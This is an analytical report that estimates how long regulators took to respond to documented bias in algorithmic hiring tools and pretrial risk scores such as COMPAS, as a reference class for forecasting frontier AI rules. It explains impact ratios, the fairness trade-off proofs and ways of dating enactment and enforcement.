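# How long it took to regulate algorithmic hiring and risk scoring, and what that says about rules for frontier AI

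## What the tools do, what the rules require, and what a base rate is

Algorithmic hiring is the use of software to score, rank or screen job applicants. Many American courts use a related tool, the pretrial risk score, which is a statistical estimate of whether an arrested person will miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Researchers and journalists documented harm from both kinds of software years before most legislatures wrote rules aimed at it, and many places still have no such rules. A lag is the time from a stated starting date to a stated end date. Lawmakers are now writing rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a forecaster who wants to know how long those rules will take might start with the lags for hiring and pretrial software.

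### Three tools

A résumé ranker takes in the text of applications, a job description and often records of people the employer previously hired or rejected. It picks out features such as skills, job titles and years of experience, weighs them with a formula that a computer has at least partly fitted to data, and gives each applicant a number, rank or label. A recruiter then typically reads from the top of the list.

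New York City law calls this kind of software an automated employment decision tool. The city's definition, which CIO Dive quotes, covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Whether the law covers a résumé ranker therefore depends on how the employer uses it. City officials' slides for the *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) describe three uses that are covered. The software's output may be the only thing that determines who gets an interview, it may count for more than human reviewers' scores, or people may pick ten applicants and the employer may then use the software to remove those it rates a poor fit. An employer who gives the software less weight than the reviewers falls outside the definition, even if the program and the applicants are identical.

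In a scored video interview, the applicant records answers to preset questions, usually with no interviewer present. Software transcribes the speech, and a model trained on earlier interviews turns the transcript into a score, either overall or for separate traits such as communication. Some products have also used tone of voice or facial movement. The recruiter receives the scores with the recordings and may watch only the highest-scoring ones. Transcription is an extra step that a résumé ranker doesn't have, and errors in it can affect the score.

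Pretrial risk scores are older in style and much simpler. One of the best known is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy, developed from 1.5 million past cases in about 300 jurisdictions. Its researchers looked for the facts that best predicted what defendants did after release and, according to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), settled on nine:

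- the person's age at arrest
- whether the current charge is violent
- whether another charge was pending
- prior misdemeanor convictions
- prior felony convictions
- prior violent convictions
- missed court dates in the past two years
- older missed court dates
- any prior sentence to incarceration

Court staff usually look these facts up in local databases, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the project that now publishes the tool. Each fact earns points, which convert to two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for a new violent offense. A clerk could do the whole calculation on paper.

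The scores then go to a judge, often with a locally written table that matches scores to release conditions. In a handout that APPR produced and Fresno County, California, posted, a person who scores 1 for missing court and 2 for a new arrest gets release on recognizance, meaning release on a promise to return. A person who scores 5 and 6 gets release with pretrial services. The handout puts the success rate at 89 percent for the score of 1 and 85 percent for the score of 2. Even with that low score of 2, then, about 15 in every 100 people have a new arrest, and the score doesn't identify which 15. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) says the tool does not replace the judge's discretion. It also labels the second outcome "new criminal arrest", where the foundation's 2016 document had "new criminal activity". The newer label is more accurate because police and court records capture arrests,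 and some people who commit crimes are never caught while some innocent people are arrested.

### Disparate impact and the impact ratio

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers two theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional. Disparate impact, as National Law Review defines it, rests on data showing that a neutral-looking practice falls harder on a protected group, and it requires no proof of intent. The Supreme Court accepted the second theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both disproportionately kept out black workers. Burrows (2026), who chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving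 Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that a résumé-scoring machine raises the same question of whether the screen measures what the job requires.

*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Justice Department Office of Legal Counsel, 2026) summarizes the three steps of a disparate impact claim. The person suing must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

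The impact ratio is a way to measure the disparity in the opening step. It is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and an employer using a résumé ranker selects 50 of the men and 30 of the women for interview:

- selection rate for men: 50 / 100 = 0.50
- selection rate for women: 30 / 100 = 0.30
- impact ratio for women: 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60

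In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), now in the Code of Federal Regulations. Under the guidelines, enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact. The employer in the example is well below that ratio and would have needed to select 40 women to reach it. Some tools give every applicant a score and reject nobody. For these, New York City's rules replace the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median. The city requires employers to obtain and publish an independent test, called a bias audit, that reports these ratios, but the audit doesn't oblige anyone to act on a bad one.

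The four-fifths guideline is a rule of thumb, and the 1978 text allows exceptions in both directions. When few people apply, a ratio below 0.80 may be due to chance. If ten men and ten women apply and the employer selects five men and three women, the ratio is again 0.60, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.80, and chance alone would often produce a gap that size. With 100 applicants of each sex and the same selection rates, chance would produce such a gap less than once in a hundred tries. When many people apply, a ratio above 0.80 can still reflect a real difference. An employer that selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.90, yet chance cannot plausibly explain a shortfall of 500 women. The agencies may still treat a gap like that as adverse impact if it also matters in practice.

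A ratio below 0.80 also leaves most of the legal question open, because the employer's defense and the search for an alternative come afterwards. The EEOC called the guideline a "rule of thumb" when applying it to AI hiring tools, JD Supra reports. Engineers sometimes mistake the guideline for the legal test. Several toolkits for checking algorithmic fairness include the four-fifths calculation as a metric, and Watkins and Chen (2024) trace the confusion that follows when people use it in settings where the legal terms have their own meaning. A result of 0.82 from such a toolkit doesn't establish whether the employer broke the law.

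The guideline's legal standing is now in doubt. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional, reasoning that liability for effects alone pushes employers to make race-based decisions. On its reading, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, a test that most résumé rankers would pass whatever their impact ratio. The federal personnel office, OPM (2026), then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC's agenda projected a final withdrawal in November 2026, effective January 2027, though National Law Review notes that this would not affect other agencies' use of the guidelines. Disparate impact liability comes from Title VII and the courts, so it will remain even if the guidelines are withdrawn, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026)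 advises employers. Title VII covers only employment, so the four-fifths guideline never applied to a judge's use of a pretrial score.

### The stages of a law

A new law on any of these tools passes through up to five stages. The first is introduction, when a legislator files a bill or, in the European Union, the European Commission publishes a proposal. Many bills never get past this stage. The second is enactment, when a bill or regulation becomes law, even if no one has to obey it yet. Legislatures often leave the details to an agency, so the third stage is rule-writing, in which the agency publishes a draft, takes comments, sometimes holds a hearing, and revises. The fourth is the application date, from which people must comply. The fifth is the first penalty, when an agency or court makes someone pay for a violation, though some laws never lead to one.

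The stages do not always happen in this order. New York City enacted its hiring law in December 2021, and the law took effect on January 1, 2023, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was still revising its rules. The department held two hearings on two drafts and, according to Byte Back, put off enforcement more than once. It then set July 5, 2023, as the day enforcement would begin, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). A postponement is a change, made after enactment, to a later application or enforcement date.

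Mixing up the stages can badly distort a lag. AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, an entry in a public database of AI laws, lists July 5, 2023, as the date the city "enacted" its rules, but that is the date they took effect. The agency had adopted them in April, and by July the law behind them was about nineteen months old. A researcher who used the database's date as the law's enactment date would overstate the lag to enactment by about a year and a half.

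Older statutes also complicate the count, because a general law such as Title VII can apply to a new tool without going through any of these stages again.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases. The cases chosen for comparison are called the reference class.

Suppose someone wants to know whether a new passport will arrive within six weeks. Twenty colleagues renewed theirs over the past year, and 15 of them got the new one within six weeks. The twenty colleagues are the reference class, and the base rate is 15 in 20, or 75 percent. But this application is going in at the start of summer, when the passport office is busy. Eight of the colleagues also applied in summer, and only three of them got their passports in time, a base rate of about 38 percent. The summer group resembles the new case more closely, but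 with only eight people in it, one different result would move the figure by more than 12 points. Choosing between the groups requires a judgment about which differences matter, and no formula settles it.

Suppose a twenty-first colleague applied nine weeks ago and is still waiting. Her case is right-censored, which means observation stopped before the event happened, so we know only that her wait is at least nine weeks. Leaving her out would make the office look faster than it is. Similarly, leaving out the many places that have never passed a law on hiring software would make the average lag look shorter than it is.

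Pretrial risk scores work the same way. The 85 percent success rate in the Fresno handout is a base rate, and its reference class is past defendants with the same score. When people argue about whether a score is fair to a particular defendant, they are often disagreeing about whether that reference class is the right one for that person.

Choosing a reference class is harder for laws than for passports. The past cases are cities, states and the European Union responding to hiring software and risk scores, while the new one is a legislature responding to frontier AI, which has different makers, harms and politics. How long was the lag in each place, and which two dates is it measured between? Does the answer help forecast when enforceable rules for frontier AI will arrive?

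## The starting date: when the harms were documented

Hiring software has several plausible starting dates, the earliest in 1988 and the latest in May 2026. A forecaster who picks freely among them can make lawmakers look slow or prompt. The best protection is to set a rule for choosing the date before calculating any lag, and to keep the date it gives even if it is inconvenient.

### Four possible rules

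The delay could be measured from the first expert warning, the earliest point at which a legislature could have known there was something to look into. But experts warn about many things that never happen, so this measure would include the time it took to confirm the warning.

Starting at the first published measurement avoids that problem, because other people can check its method and number. But employers, vendors and courts hold the data, and outsiders may not get it until long after the harm began.

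The date of the first report to reach the general public probably best fits how legislatures work, since most legislators read the news and few read statistics journals. But this date is harder to define, because someone has to decide how many readers count as the general public, and a news story can be thin or wrong.

The first official finding of injury, by a court, regulator or commission, is the most credible evidence of harm, because a body with legal powers has investigated and concluded that the software hurt people. However, counting from that date would let a government shorten its measured delay in regulating by not investigating.

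### Hiring software

The oldest case is from St George's Hospital Medical School in London, where Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to do the first screening of student applicants. He modeled it on the admissions staff's existing choices, and by 1979 its gradings correlated 90 to 95 percent with theirs. By 1982 it did all of the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and people from racial minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record.

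In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the UK's Commission for Racial Equality. Collier (2020) recalled that when he spoke to Franglen about it, Franglen replied, "It used to be worse." The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Discussing the finding in *A blot on the profession*, published in the *British Medical Journal* on March 5, 1988, Lowry and Macpherson (1988) wrote that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. They also stressed that the program had only copied the staff's existing bias. The commission chose not to serve a formal notice on the school, which offered places to three people it had earlier rejected.

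The AI Incident Database's copy of the same editorial, *A Blot on the Profession*, is dated 1998, and using that year would put the starting date ten years too late.

The St George's case includes both an official finding and a number. It involved applications to medical school rather than jobs, but the mechanism was the one that later worried people about hiring tools, in which software learns from past human choices and repeats them.

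Experts had warned in print about hiring algorithms by 2017. On October 17 of that year, Ghosh (2017) drew on his time as an Obama White House adviser to argue in *AI is the future of hiring* that such algorithms could entrench bias. That February, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) had already cited work by Barocas and Selbst on algorithms and employment discrimination law. Any starting date set by the earliest known warning may move back if someone finds an earlier one.

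On October 10, 2018, Reuters published the best-known story about a biased hiring tool, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. In 2014, a team at Amazon had begun building models that rated applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. They marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. By 2015, Amazon realized that the ratings were not gender-neutral. Its engineers neutralized those terms but had no guarantee that the models would not find other ways to discriminate, and the company disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

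The story is famous, but it contains no selection rates, so nobody can calculate an impact ratio from it, and it identifies no woman who lost a job. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Bias was not the only defect, since the models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. The story does document that a large employer found a disparity in its own software and could not be sure of removing it. The public learned this about three years after the company did.

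Two months later, on December 10, 2018, the research group Upturn published a broader review, *Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen, 2018). Rieke and Bogen attended industry conferences and studied products, vendors' documents and existing research. They concluded that bias will arise in predictive hiring tools "by default" unless someone acts to prevent it. In one example, a résumé screening company's model had picked out the name Jared and high school lacrosse as strong signs of success. They asked the EEOC to begin considering new regulations under Title VII. Their warning is careful, but they did not test a tool on applicants, so the review does not measure bias.

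On November 6, 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission about HireVue, a large vendor of scored video interviews. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the complaint alleged that HireVue assessed candidates for more than 700 employers and based 10 to 30 percent of a candidate's score on facial expressions. It also alleged that the company falsely denied using facial recognition and that its secret scoring was unfair to applicants. EPIC argued only that algorithms like these are likely to be biased, and its summary of the complaint includes no measured difference between groups. HireVue announced on January 12, 2021, that it would stop using facial analysis and, according to EPIC (2021), acknowledged the public outcry. The complaint and HireVue's decision may both be signs of a real problem, but neither is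 a finding that applicants were harmed.

There were still no measurements of hiring tools in use when New York City's council took up its bill. Raghavan (2020), in *Testimony of Manish Raghavan before New York City Council Committee on Technology*, supported the bill and warned about tools that judge one group's candidates less accurately than another's. Such a tool can recommend candidates from every group at similar rates, and so satisfy the four-fifths guideline, while passing over the best candidates in one group. The evidence he cited of this failure came from studies of face classification and speech recognition, not from hiring software.

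The first large measurement of a deployed hiring tool across many employers, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al.), came out in May 2026. It covers about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics scored for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the client's current employees in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model then marked each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend".

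The four-fifths guideline applies to each job separately, and the tool fell short of it in some jobs although it met the threshold overall. Across all applications, it recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Among the 772 positions with enough Black applicants to test, 136 (17.6 percent) had a ratio below 0.80 and a statistically significant difference. Correcting for the number of tests reduced the share to 10.6 percent. About a quarter of the applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact against them, as did 15 percent of those from Asian applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the same team, estimates that 40,000 more applications from these two groups would have advanced if the tool had recommended them at the same rate as the most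 favored group.

This evidence also has gaps. Only about 40 percent of applicants reported their race, and the data contain the vendor's recommendations, not the employers' final decisions. Even so, Bommasani and colleagues describe it as the first demonstration of adverse impact in deployed algorithmic hiring. If that is right, a strict measurement rule would set the starting date at May 2026, more than four years after New York City enacted its law, which would make the city's lag negative.

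The same data also show that one vendor's software repeatedly rejected some applicants, a harm the older debate had barely addressed. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent got "do not recommend" every time, more than chance would produce if the decisions were independent. The dates chosen below concern unequal treatment of groups, so measuring the regulatory lag for repeated rejection would require a separate starting date.

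### Language models as résumé screeners

Many employers can now use general-purpose language models to read résumés, and recent tests of these models complicate the idea of a single documented harm. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) adapted a classic experiment in which researchers send employers matched applications under different names. It used 6,006 real job postings and 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates, identical except that one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. Fourteen models then decided whether to offer each candidate a phone screen.

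GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced White-named candidates 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-named ones. An earlier field experiment found a slightly smaller gap of 1.6 points among human recruiters at 108 large companies. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favored Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are not significant after correcting for multiple tests. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men, while most of the newer models favored women. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in how companies train models after the initial stage explain the reversal, but they did not test this.

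A gap of three percentage points would breach the four-fifths guideline only if the favored group's selection rate were below 15 percent. Many employers select a smaller share than that, so the gaps are not trivial, but the percentages alone are not enough to determine whether a tool would fail a bias audit.

The results differ when models estimate a salary instead of answering yes or no. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. In all ten pairings of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher for the male versions.

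Some of that gap comes from wording. The male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions adjectives such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. Keita and colleagues ran a smaller test on 300 résumés and four models, changing only the name, title and pronouns. Three of the four models still gave the male version a higher estimate in the role of a recruiter, but only one did in the role of a senior expert.

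The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, because they used different outputs and mostly different models. Neither observed a real employer. They do raise the question of whether the starting date should reset with each new kind of software. Keeping the original date seems better, because there is always a newer tool, so resetting would make every lag short, and because the laws in question cover selection by software in general. The drawback is that the harm first documented in one tool may be absent or reversed in a later one.

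### COMPAS and the Broward County data

Research on risk scores started earlier and used better data, because courts keep public records. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, summarizes the earlier studies. In 2006 Kevin Whiteacre, of the Salvation Army's correctional services program, studied 532 men on work release whom staff had scored with a tool called the Level of Service Inventory-Revised. The tool wrongly classed 42.7 percent of African Americans as high risk, against 27.7 percent of Caucasians. Whiteacre urged correctional facilities to check their own scores in the same way. In 2013 Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh examined 19 tools in use in the United States and found that for most of them, only one or two American studies, often run by the people who built the tool, had tested whether the scores predicted anything. Eric Holder,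 as attorney general, asked the U.S. Sentencing Commission to study possible bias in the scores, but the commission told ProPublica it was not doing so.

ProPublica did the analysis itself. Its subject was COMPAS, a commercial product of the company Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10, partly from a questionnaire. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica obtained the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and checked who was booked into jail for a new offense within two years. It published the results in ProPublica's *Machine Bias* on May 23, 2016. The central table covers 7,214 people and treats any score above 4 as higher risk:

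| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk score, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |

The third and fourth rows show the evidence against COMPAS. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to have had a low-risk score.

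Northpointe based its defense on the last row, which shows that a higher-risk score meant about the same thing for both groups. Statisticians call this property predictive parity. Flores and colleagues made a related argument in reply to ProPublica, finding that COMPAS was well calibrated, meaning that people with the same score had about the same chance of a new arrest whatever their race. Chouldechova checked the Broward County data and found both arguments broadly right. She also found that the unequal error rates were real, and that raising the cutoff to 7, as some critics had proposed, did not remove them.

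Both sides could be right because of a piece of arithmetic. Chouldechova showed that for any score with a cutoff:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group arrested again, PPV is the share of those with higher-risk scores who are arrested again, and FNR is the share of those arrested again who had low scores. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60 percent and an FNR of 35 percent for both groups. In the group where 51 percent are arrested again, the false positive rate is 1.04 × 0.67 × 0.65, or 45 percent. In the group where 39 percent are, it is 0.64 × 0.67 × 0.65, or 28 percent. The 17-point gap comes entirely from the difference in rearrest rates. Adjusting the tool can move the inequality to another measure but cannot remove it from all three.

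Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, had proved a related result without using a cutoff. Their three conditions were calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups among people who are later arrested, and equal average scores across groups among people who are not. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

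The proofs take arrest rates as given, but those rates may themselves be unfair. A 2013 study of another tool, quoted by ProPublica, suggested that bias in the justice system may distort the measurement of "true" recidivism. If police arrest black residents more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51 and 39 percent reflects policing, and calibration against arrests would hide the problem.

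Unequal errors in risk scores harm people when a court acts on them. If a judge detained everyone with a higher-risk score, 45 of every 100 black defendants who would not have reoffended would be jailed, compared with 23 of every 100 such white defendants. ProPublica's table counts scores, not detentions, so it does not show how many people were kept in jail because of their scores.

### Does a disputed harm start the clock?

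The case for a later starting date is that early claims are sometimes wrong, and a lag measured from a false alarm is meaningless. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building ProPublica's dataset had inflated the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, which were the core of ProPublica's case.

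So the main facts held up, but people still disagreed about which measure of fairness matters more. The two proofs show that more data cannot settle this, and a starting date that depended on agreement might never arrive. It therefore seems reasonable to start counting when the facts in a report have survived challenge, even if people still disagree about whether those facts amount to unfairness. Some legislators might have read the same evidence and decided in good faith that no law was needed. That is not a reason to change the date, since the lag measures how long regulation took, not whether anyone should have moved faster.

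The choice makes little difference here unless the standard is very strict. Starting from Kleinberg and colleagues' proof in September 2016 would make the date about four months later, and waiting for the corrected data in 2019 would make it about three years later.

The dispute over Amazon is about whether recruiters used its models to evaluate candidates. The company denied that they had, but it did not deny that the models had favored men. The 2018 story is therefore good evidence that the models were biased, but weak evidence that they harmed applicants. The HireVue complaint is weaker evidence of harm because it reports no disparity that could be confirmed or refuted.

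### The dates for the calculation

| Rule | Hiring software | Risk scores |
|---|---|---|
| First expert warning | October 17, 2017, or earlier | 2006, or earlier |
| First published measurement | May 2026 (March 5, 1988, if medical school admissions count) | May 23, 2016, for pretrial use (2006 if work release counts) |
| First report to reach the general public | October 10, 2018 | May 23, 2016 |
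| First official finding of injury | None known for hiring (March 5, 1988, for admissions) | None known |

The main starting date is the publication date of the first report that told the general public about a disparity in a specific tool and whose account of that disparity has survived challenge. That date is October 10, 2018 for hiring software and May 23, 2016 for risk scores. Of the four rules, only this one gives a usable date in both fields without borrowing one from a related use. Within a year of the ProPublica investigation, Kleinberg and colleagues and Chouldechova were both describing it as widely publicized, which supports treating it as public knowledge. The hiring date is weaker because there is doubt about whether Amazon's tool affected any applicant.

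The alternative starting date is that of the first published measurement of a disparity in software used on real people, including software for closely related decisions. That gives March 5, 1988, for hiring, based on St George's, and 2006 for risk scores, based on Whiteacre's study. Critics might object that few legislators could have heard of either finding, so the dates work best as an upper limit on the lags. The 1988 date is when the editorial appeared, and the commission's finding was slightly older. The calculation uses July 1, 2006, for Whiteacre's study because only its year is established here, so that date could be off by up to six months either way.

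## The end date: when a rule becomes enforceable

A lag also needs an end date, and one law can have several. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026), a simulation of how institutions catch up with new technology, measures a lag of 610 days, or 1.67 years, from the launch of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, to the day the EU AI Act entered into force, August 1, 2024. But no employer in Europe had to change its hiring software on that day. The Act's main duties for such software now apply from December 2, 2027, and a lag measured to that date would be five years.

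### A test for any law

Six questions establish how far a law has got:

1. Is it binding?
2. Does it apply today?
3. Who can enforce it?
4. What is the penalty?
5. Are the implementing rules finished?
6. Has anyone paid a penalty?

A rule is enforceable if it is binding, it applies today, and an agency or a private person can seek penalties against violators or sue them. The first four questions therefore usually settle whether a rule is enforceable. The fifth matters only if people cannot comply until the rules exist. The sixth never matters, because an unused law can still be enforced.

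A binding text imposes a duty, while guidance only recommends. New York City's law, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144*, makes it "unlawful" for an employer to use an automated employment decision tool without a recent bias audit. To find out whether a law applies today, a reader has to find its separate application date and check for any later amendment that moved it. Hauerstock and Boyce write in *When Do Ontario Acts and Regulations Come into Force?* that an Ontario act binds nobody until it comes into force. Similarly, nobody can enforce the obligations in a European regulation until its date of application, according to *FAQ n.19112* from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency.

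The enforcer may be an agency, a government lawyer or a person the violation harmed, but not an office that can only study and advise. The penalty may be a fine, damages or a court order. Its size does not affect whether the rule counts as enforceable, but the record should include it. Even small fines can add up. Under New York City's bias audit law, the fine is $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each one after that, according to the schedule reproduced by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2022). Each day of use is a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool on 30 days could owe $43,725 if the city charged every day on that scale.

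### Five end dates

| End date | What it is | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Enactment | The day a bill or regulation becomes law | How long did lawmakers take to agree on a rule? |
| Application | The day from which people must comply | When did employers or courts have to change what they do? |
| Completed rules | The day the final implementing rules take effect | When did the detailed requirements become fixed? |
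| Start of enforcement | The first day on which an agency or private person can act against a violation | When did people gain protection? |
| First penalty | The day an agency or court first makes a violator pay | When did anyone first use the law? |

Forecasters should use the enactment date to judge whether politicians are willing to act, because by then a majority has voted for the rule. To predict when people will have protection, they should use the date enforcement starts, which is also when a rule becomes enforceable under the test.

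Legal vocabulary makes it easy to mix up a law's dates. The New York City Council passed its bill in November 2021, but AGORA dates its enactment to December 11. *Effective Dates* (2022), from the Center for Public Health Law Research, warns legal researchers not to confuse a law's effective date with the dates of its passage, signature or approval. When a bill contains no effective date, the state's default rule sets one. In Illinois, a bill passed on May 31 takes effect the following January 1, and one passed a day later takes effect five months after that, on June 1.

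People may not have to comply with a law on its effective date. According to Capitol Weekly, California's constitution fixes when a statute takes effect, but the legislature chooses the operative date, when the statute's requirements begin. This report uses the operative date as the application date for California. EU regulations enter into force first and apply later. The report uses entry into force as the EU enactment date because EASA describes it as the point at which a regulation legally exists, although the AI Act was signed seven weeks earlier. When an agency makes a rule under powers it already has, as agencies did in California, the enactment date is the day the regulation becomes final.

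For completed rules, the end date should be when the rules take effect, not when the agency first publishes the final text. *Impact of State Stroke Systems of Care Laws on Stroke Outcomes*, which compared state laws on stroke treatment, used the effective date where a statute ordered an agency to write regulations. For New York City, this makes the end date July 2023 rather than April.

Agencies take time to complete rules after a law is enacted partly because the job is hard. Wansley argued in *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) that American federal agencies put off rules on new technologies because they must answer public comments, weigh costs and benefits and survive a court challenge before they have good information. Firms can add to the work by flooding an agency with comments. Meanwhile the industry grows and organizes, and by the time the agency has the evidence, it may have lost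 the political support. Wansley was writing mainly about agencies that had no new statute telling them to act. A statute that orders an agency to write rules removes part of the problem, but the agency still has to work out what the rules should require.

The date of the first penalty is the hardest to interpret, because a law without penalties may be unenforced or may be one that everybody obeys. *Assessing barriers to health insurance and threats to equity in comparative perspective* notes that passing a health law does not guarantee that it will be implemented, implemented on time, or enforced. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga said that her department, which enforces New York City's bias audit law, had not received a significant number of complaints and took an "education-first approach". She also said that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination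 and had received no new resources for the job. Few complaints are weak evidence of compliance, since applicants may not know that software scored them. By November 2026 the department had a new commissioner, more staff and a bigger budget, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) was advising companies to list their automated employment decision tools before the department contacted them. The date of a first penalty can depend on who runs the agency, so it is a poor measure of how fast a legislature moved.

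### Rulings on hard cases

Some laws, like Illinois's 2019 law on video interviews, impose a duty but state no penalty. The duty is enforceable only if another law supplies a remedy, so a reader has to check the rest of the code before deciding. If there is no remedy, the law has an enactment date and an application date, but its start of enforcement is left open because an employer who ignores the duty faces no legal consequence.

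Duties that governments impose on their own agencies need the same treatment. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) examines North Carolina's framework for its own AI systems, which directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but states that it creates no enforceable right. An agency head can discipline staff who ignore the framework, but a person who never got a notice cannot invoke it. Such duties can also be removed without a vote. A 2024 federal memorandum required agencies to give people notice and a way to opt out, and its replacement in April 2025 dropped both requirements. These duties are still worth recording, because many organizations obey duties that carry no penalty and some people will have benefited, but this does not show that anyone could have insisted on compliance.

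A legislature can postpone the date a law applies without changing its enactment date. The European Union did this with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the AI Act's duties for many high-risk AI systems were due to apply. *Article 113* of the amended Act delays the duties for one group of these systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. That group includes AI in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until the duties apply, the case is right-censored, meaning its end date is not yet known, because the scheduled date could move again.

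An agency can also postpone enforcement without changing the application date, as New York City's did. Each earlier date should stay in the record, because sources written before a postponement will give it. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, February 2023) said that employers would need audits from April 15. That was the plan at the time, but enforcement began on July 5.

Colorado replaced its AI Act before it applied, in May 2026 according to Gaikwad and colleagues. The original law and its replacement therefore get separate rows. The original keeps its enactment date, because the legislature did agree on a rule that day, but its other dates will always be blank, because nobody ever had to obey it. The wait for protection continues until the replacement becomes enforceable. The replacement doesn't count as a postponement, which would change when a duty starts but not what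 it requires. Where an amendment delays some duties and replaces others, each duty needs to be checked separately.

A voluntary standard has no end date because it isn't enforceable, however detailed it is or however many companies say they follow it. Government AI institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere write such standards and test models, but *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) points out that the institutes cannot set conditions on a system's use or order a recall. Counting voluntary documents would make the world look much more regulated than it is. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22 percent of the provisions it mapped were in binding law.

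If a statute or regulation makes a standard compulsory, the end dates are those of the statute or regulation. Voluntary standards can also delay binding rules. The EU's reasons for its postponement included delays in work on the technical standards that companies were expected to use to show compliance, and in national governments' preparations.

Some laws require courts to use pretrial risk scores. Even when these laws are binding, in force and obeyed, they don't end the lag, which is the wait for protection from a harm that the tool can cause. Suppose a statute requires judges to consult a score before deciding on release, and also requires the state to test the score for racial disparities every three years. The two duties need separate rows, and only the testing duty can supply an end date, because it limits the tool while the other spreads its use. The scores may themselves protect defendants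 by replacing cash bail or a judge's hunches, as supporters of such laws could argue, but that would be protection from a different harm.

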